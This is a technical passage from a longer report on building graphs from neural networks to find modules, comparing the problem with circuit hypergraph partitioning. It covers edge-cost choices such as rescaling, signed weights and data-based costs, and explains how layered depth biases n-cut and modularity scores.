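The numbers in the third column are the same for every way of halving the layers, so none of these representations can show which cuts within a layer are good unless it includes the weights.

### When a graph can reproduce hypergraph cuts

Choosing better edge weights doesn't remove the error. In *Modeling Hypergraphs by Graphs*, Ihler, Wagner and Wagner (1992) first considered graphs with the same vertices as a given hypergraph. They proved that, in general, no such graph has the same total cut weight as the hypergraph for every division of the vertices into two sides.

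No set of pairwise edge weights can reproduce a four-pin net that adds 1 to the cut weight whenever its pins are separated. Suppose some choice of weights for the six possible edges did. Splitting off one pin cuts all of that pin's edges, so their weights must add up to 1. Summing over the four pins gives 4 and counts every edge twice, so the six weights total 2. There are three ways to divide the pins into two pairs, and each edge is cut in two of them, so the cut weights of the three divisions add up to 4. They should add up to 3, because the net adds 1 in each division. The argument doesn't assume positive weights, so allowing negative ones doesn't help.

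Ihler and colleagues then allowed extra vertices, as in the star expansion, with each one placed on whichever side minimizes the cut weight. They could then construct a suitable graph using both positive and negative weights, but doing so with positive weights alone is still impossible in general. This is a serious restriction in practice, because partitioners such as KaHyPar accept only positive weights.

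Their result concerns undirected graphs. Veldt and colleagues describe a directed construction by Lawler, from the 1970s, that does reproduce the cost of a net of any size. It adds two vertices, e′ and e″, for each net:

- Every pin has an edge to e′ with infinite weight.
- e″ has an edge to every pin with infinite weight.
- A single edge from e′ to e″ has weight ω(e).

The cut must separate a chosen source vertex from a chosen target vertex, and only edges from the source side to the target side count. If any pin is on the source side, e′ must be there too, since otherwise the cut would include an infinite edge. Likewise, if any pin is on the target side, e″ must be there too. Splitting a net therefore cuts the edge from e′ to e″ exactly once, no matter how many pins are on each side.

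This differs from partitioning because it sets no limit on the size of the two sides, but it is still useful as a subroutine. Schlag and colleagues, for example, improve an existing partition by computing maximum flows between pairs of groups. Finding a maximum flow is equivalent to finding a minimum cut between a source and a target.

Veldt and colleagues also ask whether every split of a net should carry the same penalty. If a net is evidence that its vertices belong together, splitting off one vertex out of twenty contradicts that evidence less than an even split does. An analyst who treats nets this way may want the clique or star penalties, even though they are wrong for wires. Suppose a four-pin net has a penalty of 1 for a 1–3 split and w for a 2–2 split. They prove that a graph can represent the source-target problem exactly when w is between 1 and 2, which includes the hyperedge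 (1), the clique (4/3) and the star (2). For w below 1, the problem is NP-hard.

### What circuit partitioners gain from hypergraphs

The theory does not establish how much the error worsens partitions of real circuits. Sajadinia, Aghdaei and Feng (2024) warn in *SHyPar* that simple clique and star conversions may hurt performance by ignoring relationships among more than two cells. Tong and colleagues provide a more direct comparison with HGNN-Part, a partitioner that builds on the earlier GenPart. Both train a neural network to propose partitions, which a conventional partitioner then improves. GenPart's network works on the clique expansion, while HGNN-Part's passes information from cells to nets and back, so it doesn't need the clique's edges.

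The table shows the average reduction in cut size relative to hMETIS. Both programs trained on the ISPD98 circuits, so the ISPD05 circuits are the fairer test.

| Circuits | Permitted share per half | GenPart | HGNN-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISPD98 | 48% to 52% | 3.32% | 3.43% |
| ISPD98 | 40% to 60% | 4.79% | 4.85% |
| ISPD05 | 48% to 52% | 3.13% | 5.02% |
| ISPD05 | 40% to 60% | 1.13% | 1.97% |

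On IBM01, with the tighter limit, GenPart cuts only two more nets than HGNN-Part. The gain on the ISPD05 circuits is larger, but the hypergraph may not explain all of it, because Tong and colleagues also changed the training objective and gave the network more information about each cell. Some of that information still comes from graphs, because the inputs include eigenvectors of both the clique and the star expansion. When they left out the star eigenvectors, the average improvement on ISPD98 fell to 3.00%, below GenPart's, although one circuit, IBM16, accounts for the shortfall.

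The memory saving is clearer. Tong and colleagues estimate that the clique version needs 2.0 to 4.4 times as much GPU memory on the ISPD98 circuits. GenPart runs out of memory on some circuits in Titan23, a set of large designs for programmable chips, but HGNN-Part can process all of them.

Even hypergraph partitioners use pairwise scores for some steps. When KaHyPar shrinks a circuit, it rates a pair of cells by adding up ω(e) / (p − 1) over the nets they share, where ω(e) is the net's weight and p is the number of cells it connects. This sum is the weight of the pair's edge in the clique expansion. KaHyPar still judges the resulting partition by counting nets. A pairwise approximation does little harm when it is used only to choose which cells to merge, because the program can correct a bad merge during refinement.

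### Which edges to use when looking for modules

For a dense network, the weighted graph of Filan and colleagues is the better starting point, because it is the only representation above in which one within-layer cut can be better than another. It resembles a star expansion, but the driver replaces the extra vertex at the center, and the edge to each reader has its own weight. That edge weight can be the magnitude of the network weight or another function of it.

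The weighted graph treats a neuron's outgoing connections as separate edges, even though they all carry the same activation. A cut that halves every layer of the classifier crosses 199,936 connections, but these carry only 1,808 different activations. For someone studying one group of neurons at a time, an outside neuron that feeds fifty members of the group is one input to understand, but it adds fifty edges to the cut in the weighted graph. However, fifty connections can change the group's behavior much more than one connection of the same strength, and a count of inputs doesn't reflect that difference. The better measure depends on whether the analyst wants few inputs to each group or little influence between groups.

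A hyperedge with weights on its pins could combine the two. Veldt and colleagues allow a different penalty for every way of splitting a net, but a net with p pins has 2^(p−1) − 1 splits, far too many to list for a 257-pin net. A rule based on the readers' weights needs only p − 1 numbers. For example, the penalty could be the largest weight magnitude among the readers outside the driver's group, so that each activation counts only once. In the 2-3-2 network, this rule gives a cut of 0.7 between the two groups, compared with 0.8 from adding up all the crossing weights.

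*Hypergraph cuts with edge-dependent vertex weights* (2022) studies a related kind of hypergraph, in which a vertex can have a different weight in each hyperedge. According to the paper, reducing the hypergraph to a graph with the same cuts is more efficient for source-target cuts than working with the penalties directly. But for balanced partitioning, an analyst would have to modify a program such as KaHyPar to use weights on pins, because it minimizes only the cut size or the connectivity metric. Large nets would still be hard for programs that move one vertex at a time to handle, since a single move seldom changes whether such a net is cut.

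### Splitting a sparse network over processors

The standard hypergraph is the right model for one use of neural network partitioning. *Partitioning Sparse Deep Neural Networks for Scalable Training and Inference* (Demirci and Ferhatosmanoglu, 2021) divides a network among many processors because it may be too large for one machine's memory. Each processor stores the incoming weights of its own neurons and computes their activations. To do this, it needs the activations of the neurons that feed them, some of which are on other processors.

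Suppose a neuron on processor A has one reader on A, two on B and one on C. Processor A sends the activation once to B, where both readers can use it, and once to C. The neuron's net touches λ(e) = 3 processors, so A sends the activation λ(e) − 1 = 2 times. This is the net's term in the connectivity metric, so summing over all nets gives the number of activations sent for each input to the network. During training, error information travels back along the same routes. B adds up its two readers' contributions and sends A the sum, so the return traffic is also λ(e) − 1. Demirci and Ferhatosmanoglu therefore give every net a cost of 2. The metric depends on which weights are nonzero, not on their values.

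The plain cut size would be a poor substitute when there are many processors, since an activation sent to one other processor would count the same as one sent to thirty. Veldt and colleagues criticize it for this, but they also suggest that a net should count for less if all but a few of its vertices stay together. That doesn't hold with this way of storing the weights, because an activation is sent to B only once whether it has one reader there or a hundred.

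Demirci and Ferhatosmanoglu partition one layer at a time, from the first layer to the last. For each layer they build a hypergraph as follows:

1. Each neuron in the layer becomes a vertex, with a weight equal to its number of incoming connections. This is a measure of how much computation it needs.
2. Each neuron in the previous layer becomes a net that contains all its readers.
3. Each net also gets one extra vertex for its driver. The program fixes this vertex to the processor that already holds the driver, so that the cut includes the cost of sending the activation from there.
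4. A hypergraph partitioner called PaToH assigns the layer's neurons to processors, with a permitted imbalance of 1%.

Each layer has its own balance constraint, so the partitioner can't cut the network between layers. The constraint is needed because a layer can't start until the previous one has finished. If each processor held whole layers, most processors would be idle while a single input passed through the network.

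The experiments used synthetic sparse networks with 120 layers, on 32 to 512 processor cores, with handwritten digits from MNIST as the inputs. The comparison was with a program that assigned the neurons of each layer to processors at random:

| Neurons per layer | Reduction in data sent | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 38% to 71% | 2.01 to 2.37 times |
| 4,096 | 75% to 80% | 1.97 to 2.96 times |
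| 16,384 | 83% to 86% | 2.10 to 3.39 times |
| 65,536 | 85% to 88% | 2.88 to 3.37 times |

Sending less data accounts for only part of the speedup. Local computation also ran 1.9 to 2.7 times faster, which Demirci and Ferhatosmanoglu attribute to a more even workload and to placing neurons that read the same activations on the same processor. Partitioning took between 2.5 seconds and 7 minutes and is done only once per network.

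Random assignment is an easy baseline to beat, as it was for IBM01. Demirci and Ferhatosmanoglu also compared their method with an established single-machine program that only performs inference (computing outputs without training). Their method ran at 0.42 to 0.69 times the program's speed on the two smaller sizes. It was 1.4 to 3.2 times faster on the two larger sizes, but it used 512 cores on a cluster of 16-core machines. The method makes most sense for networks that don't fit on one machine.

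The choice also depends on sparsity. If every layer of the dense classifier is split between two processors, all 1,808 activations have to cross between them, whichever neurons go where. This is the same count as before. It hides differences between partitions that matter when looking for modules, but it accurately measures traffic, which is the same for every such partition.

The resulting groups are not evidence of functional modules. In these experiments the weights started out random and the partition depended only on which connections the generator had created, so the program could compute the groups before training, and training left them unchanged. In a pruned network, the pattern of connections comes partly from training, so groups that reduce traffic might overlap with functional ones. But a processor still has to receive an activation even if all its neurons multiply it by 0.001,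 while an analyst looking for functional modules could safely ignore a connection that weak.

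## Turn signed real-valued weights into edge costs

A circuit's designer sets the cost of cutting each wire, usually at 1, whereas a neural network's edge costs come from training. Filan and colleagues use the absolute values of the weights, which are simple but depend on how each neuron's weights happen to be scaled. Absolute values also hide cancellation between positive and negative weights, and they leave the graph with many edges whose costs are close to zero.

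### A neuron's scale is arbitrary

A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, so doubling the sum doubles the output. This leaves a free choice at every hidden neuron. Multiply its incoming weights and bias by any positive number c, divide its outgoing weights by c, and the network computes exactly the same function. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, illustrate this with a single neuron that has incoming weight v, bias w and outgoing weight u:

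(u / c) · ReLU(cvx + cw) = u · ReLU(vx + w)

The edge costs do change, and the partition can change with them. Suppose a neuron h has one incoming connection of weight 1 from a group of neurons in earlier layers and one outgoing connection of weight 1 to a group in later layers. Each group also has internal edges with a total weight of 5. At c = 1, h can join either group with the same n-cut:

| c | Incoming weight | Outgoing weight | n-cut with h in the upstream group | n-cut with h in the downstream group |
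|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.995 |
| 1/10 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.995 | 0.013 |

All three networks give the same output for every input, but h clearly belongs upstream at c = 10 and downstream at c = 1/10.

Rescaling is less disruptive when a neuron's heavy incoming and outgoing weights lie in the same group. In the 2-3-2 network, h1's heaviest connections are to x1 and y1, which are in its group. Rescaling h1 by 10 raises the n-cut of the two groups from 0.271 to 0.324 but gives no reason to move h1.

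A trained network has a definite scale, but it comes largely from the initial weights and the training method. Lebeurrier and colleagues note that, because of the rescaling symmetry, gradient descent with infinitely small steps conserves certain quantities. For each hidden neuron, one such quantity is the sum of squares of its incoming weights and bias minus the sum of squares of its outgoing weights. A penalty on squared weights (L2 regularization) pushes this difference towards zero, but neither the conservation nor the penalty is related to modules.

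### Normalizing the weights

One remedy is to bring every neuron to the same scale before building the graph. Filan and colleagues give a procedure that goes through the hidden layers in order and does the following for each neuron:

1. Compute x, the square root of the sum of squares of the incoming weights and the bias.
2. Multiply the incoming weights and the bias by √2 / x, so that their norm becomes √2.
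3. Multiply the outgoing weights by x / √2 to compensate.

They chose √2 to keep the benefits of He initialization, a common way to initialize ReLU networks that gives each neuron's incoming weights a norm of about √2.

However, they used this procedure only with a training penalty that rewards networks for being easy to cluster. Without the procedure, training could have reduced the penalty just by rescaling neurons, because a graph with more weights near zero is easier to cut. For the ordinary MNIST and Fashion-MNIST classifiers, they computed n-cuts from the weights as trained. The shuffle control doesn't correct for neuron scaling, because rescaling a neuron changes the set of weights in its layer and so changes the n-cuts of the shuffled networks too, though not necessarily by the same amount.

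Batch normalization, a step between layers, adds another scale. It subtracts a running mean from each neuron's weighted sum, divides by a running standard deviation, multiplies by a learned factor γ and adds a learned constant. Doubling the incoming weights also doubles the standard deviation and leaves the output the same, so the size of the raw weights means very little. Filan and colleagues therefore divide the weights by the standard deviation and multiply them by γ. This removes the dependence on the size of the raw weights, but one can still multiply γ and the learned constant by c and divide the next layer's weights by c.

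Normalization makes the graph the same for all rescaled versions of a network, but which graph one gets is still a matter of convention:

- The constant matters. In the example above, a norm of √2 gives h an incoming weight of 1.41 and an outgoing weight of 0.71, so h joins the upstream group. A norm of 1 leaves it tied. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, use a norm of 1 for a different purpose.
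- So does the side. One could fix the norm of the outgoing weights, or make the two norms equal.
- The width of the layers still affects the balance. If the classifier's weights follow a bell curve and every neuron has an incoming norm of √2, the absolute incoming weights of a neuron in the first hidden layer add up to about 32 and its outgoing ones to about 18. The only reason is that it has 784 inputs and 256 readers.

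Lebeurrier and colleagues list several criteria for choosing a scale, such as making the weights as small as possible overall. They show that several of these criteria give the same scale on toy examples but not on larger models. All of them are meant to improve training, so there is no particular reason to expect any of them to reveal modules.

### Costs based on whole paths

Another option is to use a quantity that rescaling does not change. Gonon and colleagues multiply the weights along each path from input to output. The factors c and 1/c from rescaling a hidden neuron cancel in this product. The cost of an edge could be the sum of the absolute values of these products over all paths through the edge.

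In the 2-3-2 network, the edge from x2 to h1 has weight −0.1, and h1's outgoing weights have magnitudes 0.7 and 0.2. The edge's cost is therefore 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.09. Gonon and colleagues prove a bound which implies that deleting this edge changes the outputs by at most 0.09 in total if no input exceeds 1 in magnitude.

| Edge cost | n-cut, weights as given | n-cut, h1 rescaled by 10 |
|---|---|---|
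| Absolute weight | 0.271 | 0.324 |
| Absolute weight after normalizing to √2 | 0.277 | 0.277 |
| Sum over paths | 0.254 | 0.254 |

One forward pass and one backward pass through the network, with every weight replaced by its absolute value, give all the sums without listing the classifier's about 34 trillion paths from an input to an output. Without biases, the costs of a hidden neuron's incoming edges add up to the same total as those of its outgoing edges, so h remains tied at every value of c. The sums ignore the signs of the products and count every neuron as active, so the bound can be far above the actual effect of a connection.

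### Absolute values hide cancellation

Take a network in which two hidden neurons both read x with weight 1, and the output subtracts one from the other. It computes y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. The graph of absolute weights nevertheless joins x to y through two routes made of edges of weight 1. Changing signs produces three other functions with exactly the same graph:

| Weights from x | Weights to y | Output | Negative weights |
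|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 and −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | x | 2 |
| 1 and −1 | 1 and 1 | absolute value of x | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 · ReLU(x) | 0 |

Training is unlikely to produce exact cancellation, but partial cancellation could be common. A similar problem arises in convolutional networks, where each connection is a small grid of weights. Filan and colleagues add up the absolute values in each grid to get one edge cost, so a grid that subtracts neighboring pixels from each other gets the same edge cost as one that adds them.

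Circuits avoid both difficulties. Inversion is part of a gate's type, so it belongs to a vertex and the wires need no sign. Synthesis software, which turns a designer's description into gates, usually removes logic that cancels and merges duplicate gates. For example, a gate that compares a signal with itself always gives the same answer, so the software replaces it with a constant. Engineers who want redundancy, such as three copies of a block that vote on the result, have to tell the software to keep the copies.

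Training doesn't include this clean-up, but an analyst can do some of it. If two ReLU neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, the analyst can merge them and add their outgoing weights. In the first network in the table, this leaves one hidden neuron with an outgoing weight of 0, which removes the false link. The method also works, after rescaling, if one neuron's incoming weights and bias are a positive multiple of the other's.

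### Partitioning with signs

Some partitioning methods accept negative edges directly. Gómez, Jensen and Arenas (2008), in *Analysis of community structure in networks of correlated data*, first show why ordinary modularity doesn't accept them. Suppose the vertices in one group have state +1, those in another have state −1, and the edge between each pair has a weight equal to the product of their states. The two groups are obvious, but ordinary modularity is 0 for every partition. The modularity formula subtracts an expected share, which negative weights can make meaningless.

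Their solution is to compare positive and negative edges with separate random graphs:

signed modularity = (w⁺ · Q⁺ − w⁻ · Q⁻) / (w⁺ + w⁻)

Here w⁺ is the total weight of the positive edges, and Q⁺ is the partition's modularity computed from those edges alone. w⁻ and Q⁻ are the same quantities for the magnitudes of the negative edges. A partition scores well if positive edges are mostly inside groups and negative edges are mostly between them.

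Kunegis, Schmidt and colleagues adapt spectral clustering in a similar way in *Spectral Analysis of Signed Graphs for Clustering, Prediction and Visualization*. In ordinary spectral clustering, a negative weight turns an edge's penalty into a reward that grows without limit as the numbers at its two ends move apart. For such edges, they instead use the magnitude of the weight times the squared sum of the two numbers, which is smallest when the numbers are exact opposites. This replaces the Laplacian with L̄ = D̄ − A, where A is the signed weight matrix and D̄ is the diagonal matrix of summed absolute weights. The corresponding cut adds up the positive edges between groups and the negative edges inside them. *Signed Laplacian for spectral clustering revisited* argues that the standard Laplacian is the more natural choice and that its negative eigenvalues help.

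All these methods assume that a negative edge means the two nodes it connects belong in different groups. This makes sense for the data they were developed for. *Community detection in networks with positive and negative links* (Traag and Bruggeman, 2008) groups countries by their alliances and disputes, and Kunegis and colleagues group tribes in New Guinea by friendship and enmity. But a negative weight in a neural network only means that one neuron's output lowers another's weighted sum.

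### What a negative weight means

The circuit c17 shows how badly the assumption can fail. Its gates are all NANDs, which invert, so someone might mark each of the six connections between gates as negative. The groups {11, 22, 23} and {10, 16, 19} would then get a perfect score, because no negative edge lies within a group and no positive edge runs between them. But this partition cuts all five nets, which is the worst possible result for the circuit.

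The 2-3-2 network has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its neuron h2 has a weight of −0.8 from x1 and one of −0.6 to y1. The table compares the original groups with a partition that moves h2 to the other group. The signed n-cut is half the value defined by Kunegis and colleagues, so that it equals the ordinary n-cut when all weights are positive.

| Score | h2 with x1, h1, y1 | h2 with x2, h3, y2 | Better if |
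|---|---|---|---|
| n-cut, absolute weights | 0.27 | 0.65 | lower |
| Modularity, absolute weights | 0.36 | 0.17 | higher |
| Signed n-cut | 0.64 | 0.07 | lower |
| Signed modularity | 0.27 | 0.45 | higher |

Both signed scores favor moving h2, but h2 gives x1 a positive effect on y1, as h1 does, because h2's two negative weights multiply to a positive number. If the neurons are ReLUs without biases and x2 is 0, y1 equals 0.64 · x1 when x1 is positive, almost entirely through h1, and 0.48 · x1 when x1 is negative, entirely through h2. Someone studying how x1 affects y1 would need both neurons.

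Negative edges can stay inside groups even where the assumption is reasonable. Gómez and colleagues applied signed modularity to 97 types of shop in Lyon, using positive edges for attraction between types and negative edges for repulsion. The resulting groups matched the Chamber of Commerce's classification better than those from ordinary modularity, scoring 0.23 instead of 0.15 on a similarity measure where identical groupings score 1. In the largest group, gas stations were both the most attracted and the most repelled type. Butchers and cake shops are also in this group but almost never have a gas station nearby.

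Kunegis and colleagues also describe an electrical analogy that suggests a better interpretation for neural networks. They model a negative edge as a resistor in series with an inverting amplifier, so the voltages at its two ends tend to be opposite. The two points still depend strongly on each other, so the inversion is no reason to treat them as separate.

An analyst could use this interpretation by running the signed method and then treating opposite points as the same. Kunegis and colleagues call a graph balanced if its vertices can be divided into two groups with only positive edges within each group and only negative edges between them. They prove that such a graph has the same eigenvectors as its absolute version, except that the coordinates of some vertices have the opposite sign. Undoing these sign changes gives the same clustering as absolute weights. The signs then affect the clustering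 only in unbalanced graphs, which contain a cycle with an odd number of negative edges.

The smallest eigenvalue of the normalized signed Laplacian helps somewhat with cancellation. The network that always outputs 0 has one negative weight in its cycle, so it is unbalanced and its eigenvalue is 0.29. The network that outputs x has two negative weights, so it is balanced and its eigenvalue is 0. But the network that computes the absolute value of x also has an eigenvalue of 0.29, even though nothing cancels in it because its two hidden neurons are never active at the same time. Distinguishing it from the network that always outputs 0 requires knowing when neurons are active, which the signed graph leaves out.

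### Small weights and thresholds

In a dense network, small weights can add up. Suppose a neuron in the classifier's first hidden layer has ten incoming weights of magnitude 1 and 774 of magnitude 0.01. The small weights make up 44% of the total magnitude. But if the inputs are independent and have equal variance, the small weights account for less than 1% of the variance of the neuron's weighted sum, because each input's contribution is proportional to its squared weight.

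This is a reason to use squared weights as costs. But pixels aren't independent, and many small weights with the same sign over a bright region can matter together. Squaring also lowers the n-cut of the 2-3-2 network from 0.271 to 0.049 without changing the network, so n-cuts are comparable only if they use the same cost function.

A threshold removes small weights and makes the graph more like a netlist, but the result can depend heavily on scale. In the 2-3-2 network, a threshold of 0.5 leaves six edges and splits the graph into two disconnected groups, with an n-cut of 0. Rescaling h1 by 10 raises the weight of its connection to x2 to 1, so the same threshold keeps that edge, and lowers the weight of its connection to y1 to 0.07, so that edge is removed. The graph is then connected. Anyone who uses a threshold should therefore normalize the weights first or apply the threshold to path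 sums.

Choosing the threshold is a separate problem. Gómez and colleagues kept only the links between shop types that differed significantly from a random placement of shops. A trained weight has no equivalent sampling error. One can raise the threshold until the network's accuracy starts to fall, which at least ties the choice to the network's performance. Pruning during training also lets the remaining weights adjust.

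After removing edges, the values of the remaining weights are still worth keeping. Filan and colleagues compared several pruned networks with a second kind of shuffle, which permutes only the nonzero weights and leaves every connection in place. The trained networks had lower n-cuts than these shuffled networks, so the sizes of the remaining weights contribute to the grouping, and setting them all to 1 would lose that contribution. The new shuffles had lower n-cuts than ordinary ones, so the choice of which connections to keep also contributes.

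### Costs that depend on data

A large weight has no effect if the neuron that drives it is never active. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST images are always black. If black is coded as 0, the weights on those pixels always have zero gradient, so without weight decay they keep their random initial values throughout training. Before pruning, these weights add noise to the graph.

One can measure a connection by what it transmits instead. Write w for its weight, a for the activation of the neuron that drives it, and g for the gradient, the rate at which a chosen output changes with the reader's weighted sum. Several costs are then possible:

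| Edge cost | Changes if one rescales the driver | Changes if one rescales the reader | Needs data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of w | yes | yes | no |
| Sum over paths | no | no | no |
| Average absolute value of w · a | no | yes | yes |
| Average absolute value of w · a · g | no | no | yes |

Activations alone aren't a safe measure. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that rescaling can put the neurons of a ReLU layer in any order of activation variance, provided none of the variances is zero. Multiplying a neuron's variance by the sum of its squared outgoing weights removes the dependence on its own scale. Rescaling a neuron that receives its output would still change the result, so the last row of the table also includes the gradient.

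The product w · a · g estimates how much the output would change without the connection. The estimate fails for some inhibitory connections. When both inputs of the 2-3-2 network are 1, the connection from x1 to h2 keeps h2 inactive. An inactive ReLU has a gradient of 0, so the product is 0 for this connection, but deleting it would turn h2 on and lower y1 by 0.12. Deleting each connection in turn and measuring the change avoids the approximation but requires 399,872 separate tests for the classifier. Single deletions also would not reveal cancellation. In the network that always outputs 0, deleting any one of the four connections changes the output for positive x, so all four would appear important.

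Data-based costs also depend on the choice of inputs. If the two inputs of the 2-3-2 network are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average of w · a has magnitude 0.12 for the connection from h2 to y1 and 0.16 for the connection from h1. With the same weights but inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, like pixel brightness, h2 is inactive seven times out of eight. The magnitude for h2 falls to 0.005 and the magnitude for h1 rises to 0.28. A circuit's nets stay the same whatever signals pass through them, so an engineer doesn't have to choose test inputs before partitioning.

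Some evidence suggests that activity is informative. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) compares weight-based and activation-based groups of neurons in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. The activation-based groups were noticeably easier to activate together than random groups of the same size in the same layer. This is partly to be expected, since neurons that tend to be active together are likely to be easy to activate together.

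The shuffle control also needs adjusting. Shuffling the weights and rerunning the data changes the activations as well as the connections, and some neurons may never become active. Shuffling the finished edge costs within each layer avoids this and keeps the same set of costs. Filan and colleagues already shuffle the edges of their convolutional networks this way.

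## Control for layers before looking for modules

The classifier's graph has edges only between adjacent layers, whatever edge weights an analyst chooses. A partitioner can therefore find structure in the graph even if training produced no modules.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the paper by Filan and colleagues, points out that neurons in the same layer have no connections to each other. A single layer therefore has no internal weight and isn't a module. But most of the weight in a block of several consecutive layers is internal, because only the connections at its ends leave the block.

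### A good score without modules

The scores below are calculated for a hypothetical network with six layers of neurons joined by five weight matrices. Each matrix has a total absolute weight of 1, spread evenly over its connections, so each neuron is connected equally strongly to every neuron in the next layer. The first and last layers have a volume of 1 each and the other four have 2 each, for a total of 10.

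A between-layer cut through the middle severs the third matrix. The cut has a weight of 1 and each half has a volume of 5, so the n-cut is 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4. The halves contain 80% of the total weight, compared with an expected 50%, so the modularity is 0.30.

| Partition | Weight cut | n-cut | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1–3 from layers 4–6 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Layers 1–2 from layers 3–6 | 20% | 0.48 | 0.22 |
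| Layer 1 from the rest | 20% | 1.11 | −0.02 |
| Half of every layer from the other half | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The effect grows with depth. With N matrices of equal weight, the middle cut has an n-cut of 2/N. Dividing a 101-layer network into ten blocks of about ten layers gives a modularity of about 0.81, although the network has no more modules than the six-layer network.

The 2-3-2 network from earlier sections is too shallow to have this problem. Any cut between its layers isolates the inputs or the outputs, and an isolated layer adds 1 to the n-cut.

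Layering can also hide real modules. Suppose the six-layer network has two equal modules that both run from input to output, and a share s of the weight in every matrix crosses between them. Separating the modules gives an n-cut of 2s, which is lower than the middle cut's 0.4 only if s is below 20%. If the modules keep 75% of the weight inside them, well above the 50% that random halves would keep, their n-cut is 0.5 and the middle cut still scores better.

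Spectral clustering favors depth even more. For the network without modules, the second eigenvector gives all neurons in a layer the same value. From the first layer to the last, the values are 1, 0.81, 0.31, −0.31, −0.81 and −1, so splitting them by sign produces the middle cut. Its eigenvalue is 0.19. The eigenvector that separates two modules has an eigenvalue of 2s, so it comes second only if s is below about 9.5%. If s is 15%, separating the modules gives the lower n-cut (0.3 instead of 0.4), but spectral clustering with two groups still returns the middle cut.

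### Where the modularity baseline puts its weight

The random graph in the modularity formula has no layers. Its expected weight between two neurons depends only on their degrees, including for pairs that the architecture never connects. In the six-layer example:

| Pairs of neurons | Expected share of weight | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| In the same layer | 18% | 0% |
| In adjacent layers | 32% | 100% |
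| In non-adjacent layers | 50% | 0% |

So 68% of the expected weight falls on pairs that cannot be connected. The same calculation gives 64% for the classifier's layer sizes when all weights are equal.

The baseline puts 50% of the weight between the two halves, but the actual share is 20%, which gives the middle cut a modularity of 0.30. Of the baseline's 50 percentage points, 42 are between non-adjacent layers, such as the first and the sixth, which the network was not built to connect. The 0.30 reflects only those missing connections, so it is not evidence that the halves are separate.

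### What happened with two groups

Filan and colleagues usually asked for 12 groups, but they also tested pruned classifiers with 2, 4, 7 and 10. For each number they measured ten networks in each of four conditions, covering both datasets with and without dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen activations to zero. They compared every network with 320 shuffles instead of the usual 50. With two groups, the average n-cuts were:

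| Dataset | Dropout | Trained networks | Their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 0.333 | 0.330 |
| MNIST | yes | 0.332 | 0.323 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 0.319 | 0.313 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 0.312 | 0.312 |

None of the 40 networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. But 37 did with 4 groups, 40 with 7 groups and 39 with 10 groups. Filan and colleagues conjecture that their main results hold for any number of groups that isn't too small.

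The exception probably arose because spectral clustering divided both the trained networks and their shuffles by depth. Shuffling weights within layers doesn't change the total weight of any matrix, and the n-cut of a cut between layers depends only on those totals. Any such cut therefore has the same n-cut in a trained network and in all 320 shuffles, so comparing them can't reveal the effect of training.

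The size of the n-cuts also fits. Suppose pruning removes the same share of every matrix and the remaining weights have the same average magnitude in each. The best between-layer cut then separates the inputs and the first hidden layer from everything else. In units of the 65,536 connections between two hidden layers, it cuts 1, and the two sides have volumes of 7.125 and 5.078:

n-cut = 1 / 7.125 + 1 / 5.078 ≈ 0.337

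This is close to the measured 0.31 to 0.33, but the agreement depends on the weights' magnitudes. If the weights after the first matrix were 40% larger on average, the result would be 0.38.

Cuts within layers could hardly explain the shuffles' scores. If the remaining weights are roughly equal, the limit for random partitions implies that halving every layer of a shuffled, pruned classifier cuts at least about 37% of the weight. This gives an n-cut of at least 0.74, more than twice what the shuffles scored.

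The groups probably did not follow the layer boundaries exactly. If they had, all shuffles of a network would have the same n-cut, but the standard deviation was about 0.003. A small departure from the boundary would explain this variation. In a shuffled network, some neurons in the second hidden layer happen to have more weight coming from the first hidden layer than going to the third. Moving the most lopsided neurons, about a quarter of the second layer, across the boundary lowers the n-cut from 0.337 to about 0.32 under the same assumptions, with the exact value varying slightly from shuffle to shuffle.

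Dividing a network by depth alone gets harder as the number of groups increases. Six layers form only three adjacent pairs, so a fourth group must either split a layer or consist of a single layer, which adds 1 to the n-cut. The arrangement of weights within layers then starts to matter, and shuffling changes that arrangement.

All this is an inference, because the published scores don't show which neurons ended up in which group. Repeating the clustering and counting how many neurons from each layer are in each group would test it directly. Analysts should do this count for any number of groups, since it takes almost no effort and shows whether the groups mostly match the layers.

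### Why depth is less of a problem in circuits

Circuits have depth too, but their paths vary in length, as in c17. Larger circuits also contain loops, most of which pass through flip-flops. Each flip-flop stores one bit and updates it when the clock ticks. A counter, for example, computes its next value from its current one, so the outputs of its flip-flops lead back to their inputs.

Albartus, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *DANA Universal Dataflow Analysis for Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering*, ran into this problem when they tried to sort flip-flops into stages by when data reaches them. They report that the obvious method, counting steps from the circuit's inputs, doesn't work at all for real designs. A processor, for example, may have the clock as its only external input and load everything else from internal memory. Counting backwards from the outputs gives different stages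 because of the loops in the circuit.

A cut between stages of a circuit may sever feedback wires as well as forward ones, so it does not necessarily sever few wires. When it does sever few, a chip designer has no reason to object. Dividing by depth is a problem only if the goal is to learn which neurons work together.

### Baselines for layered graphs

One remedy is to stop the modularity baseline from putting weight on impossible pairs. Barber (2007), in *Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks*, did this for graphs with two kinds of vertices and edges only between different kinds, such as people and the events they attend. He shows that the standard baseline always penalizes putting two vertices of the same kind in one group. His own baseline sets the expected weight of such pairs to 0. For a vertex of one kind with degree kᵢ and one of the other kind with degree dⱼ, it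 is

expected weight = kᵢ · dⱼ / m

where m is the total edge weight.

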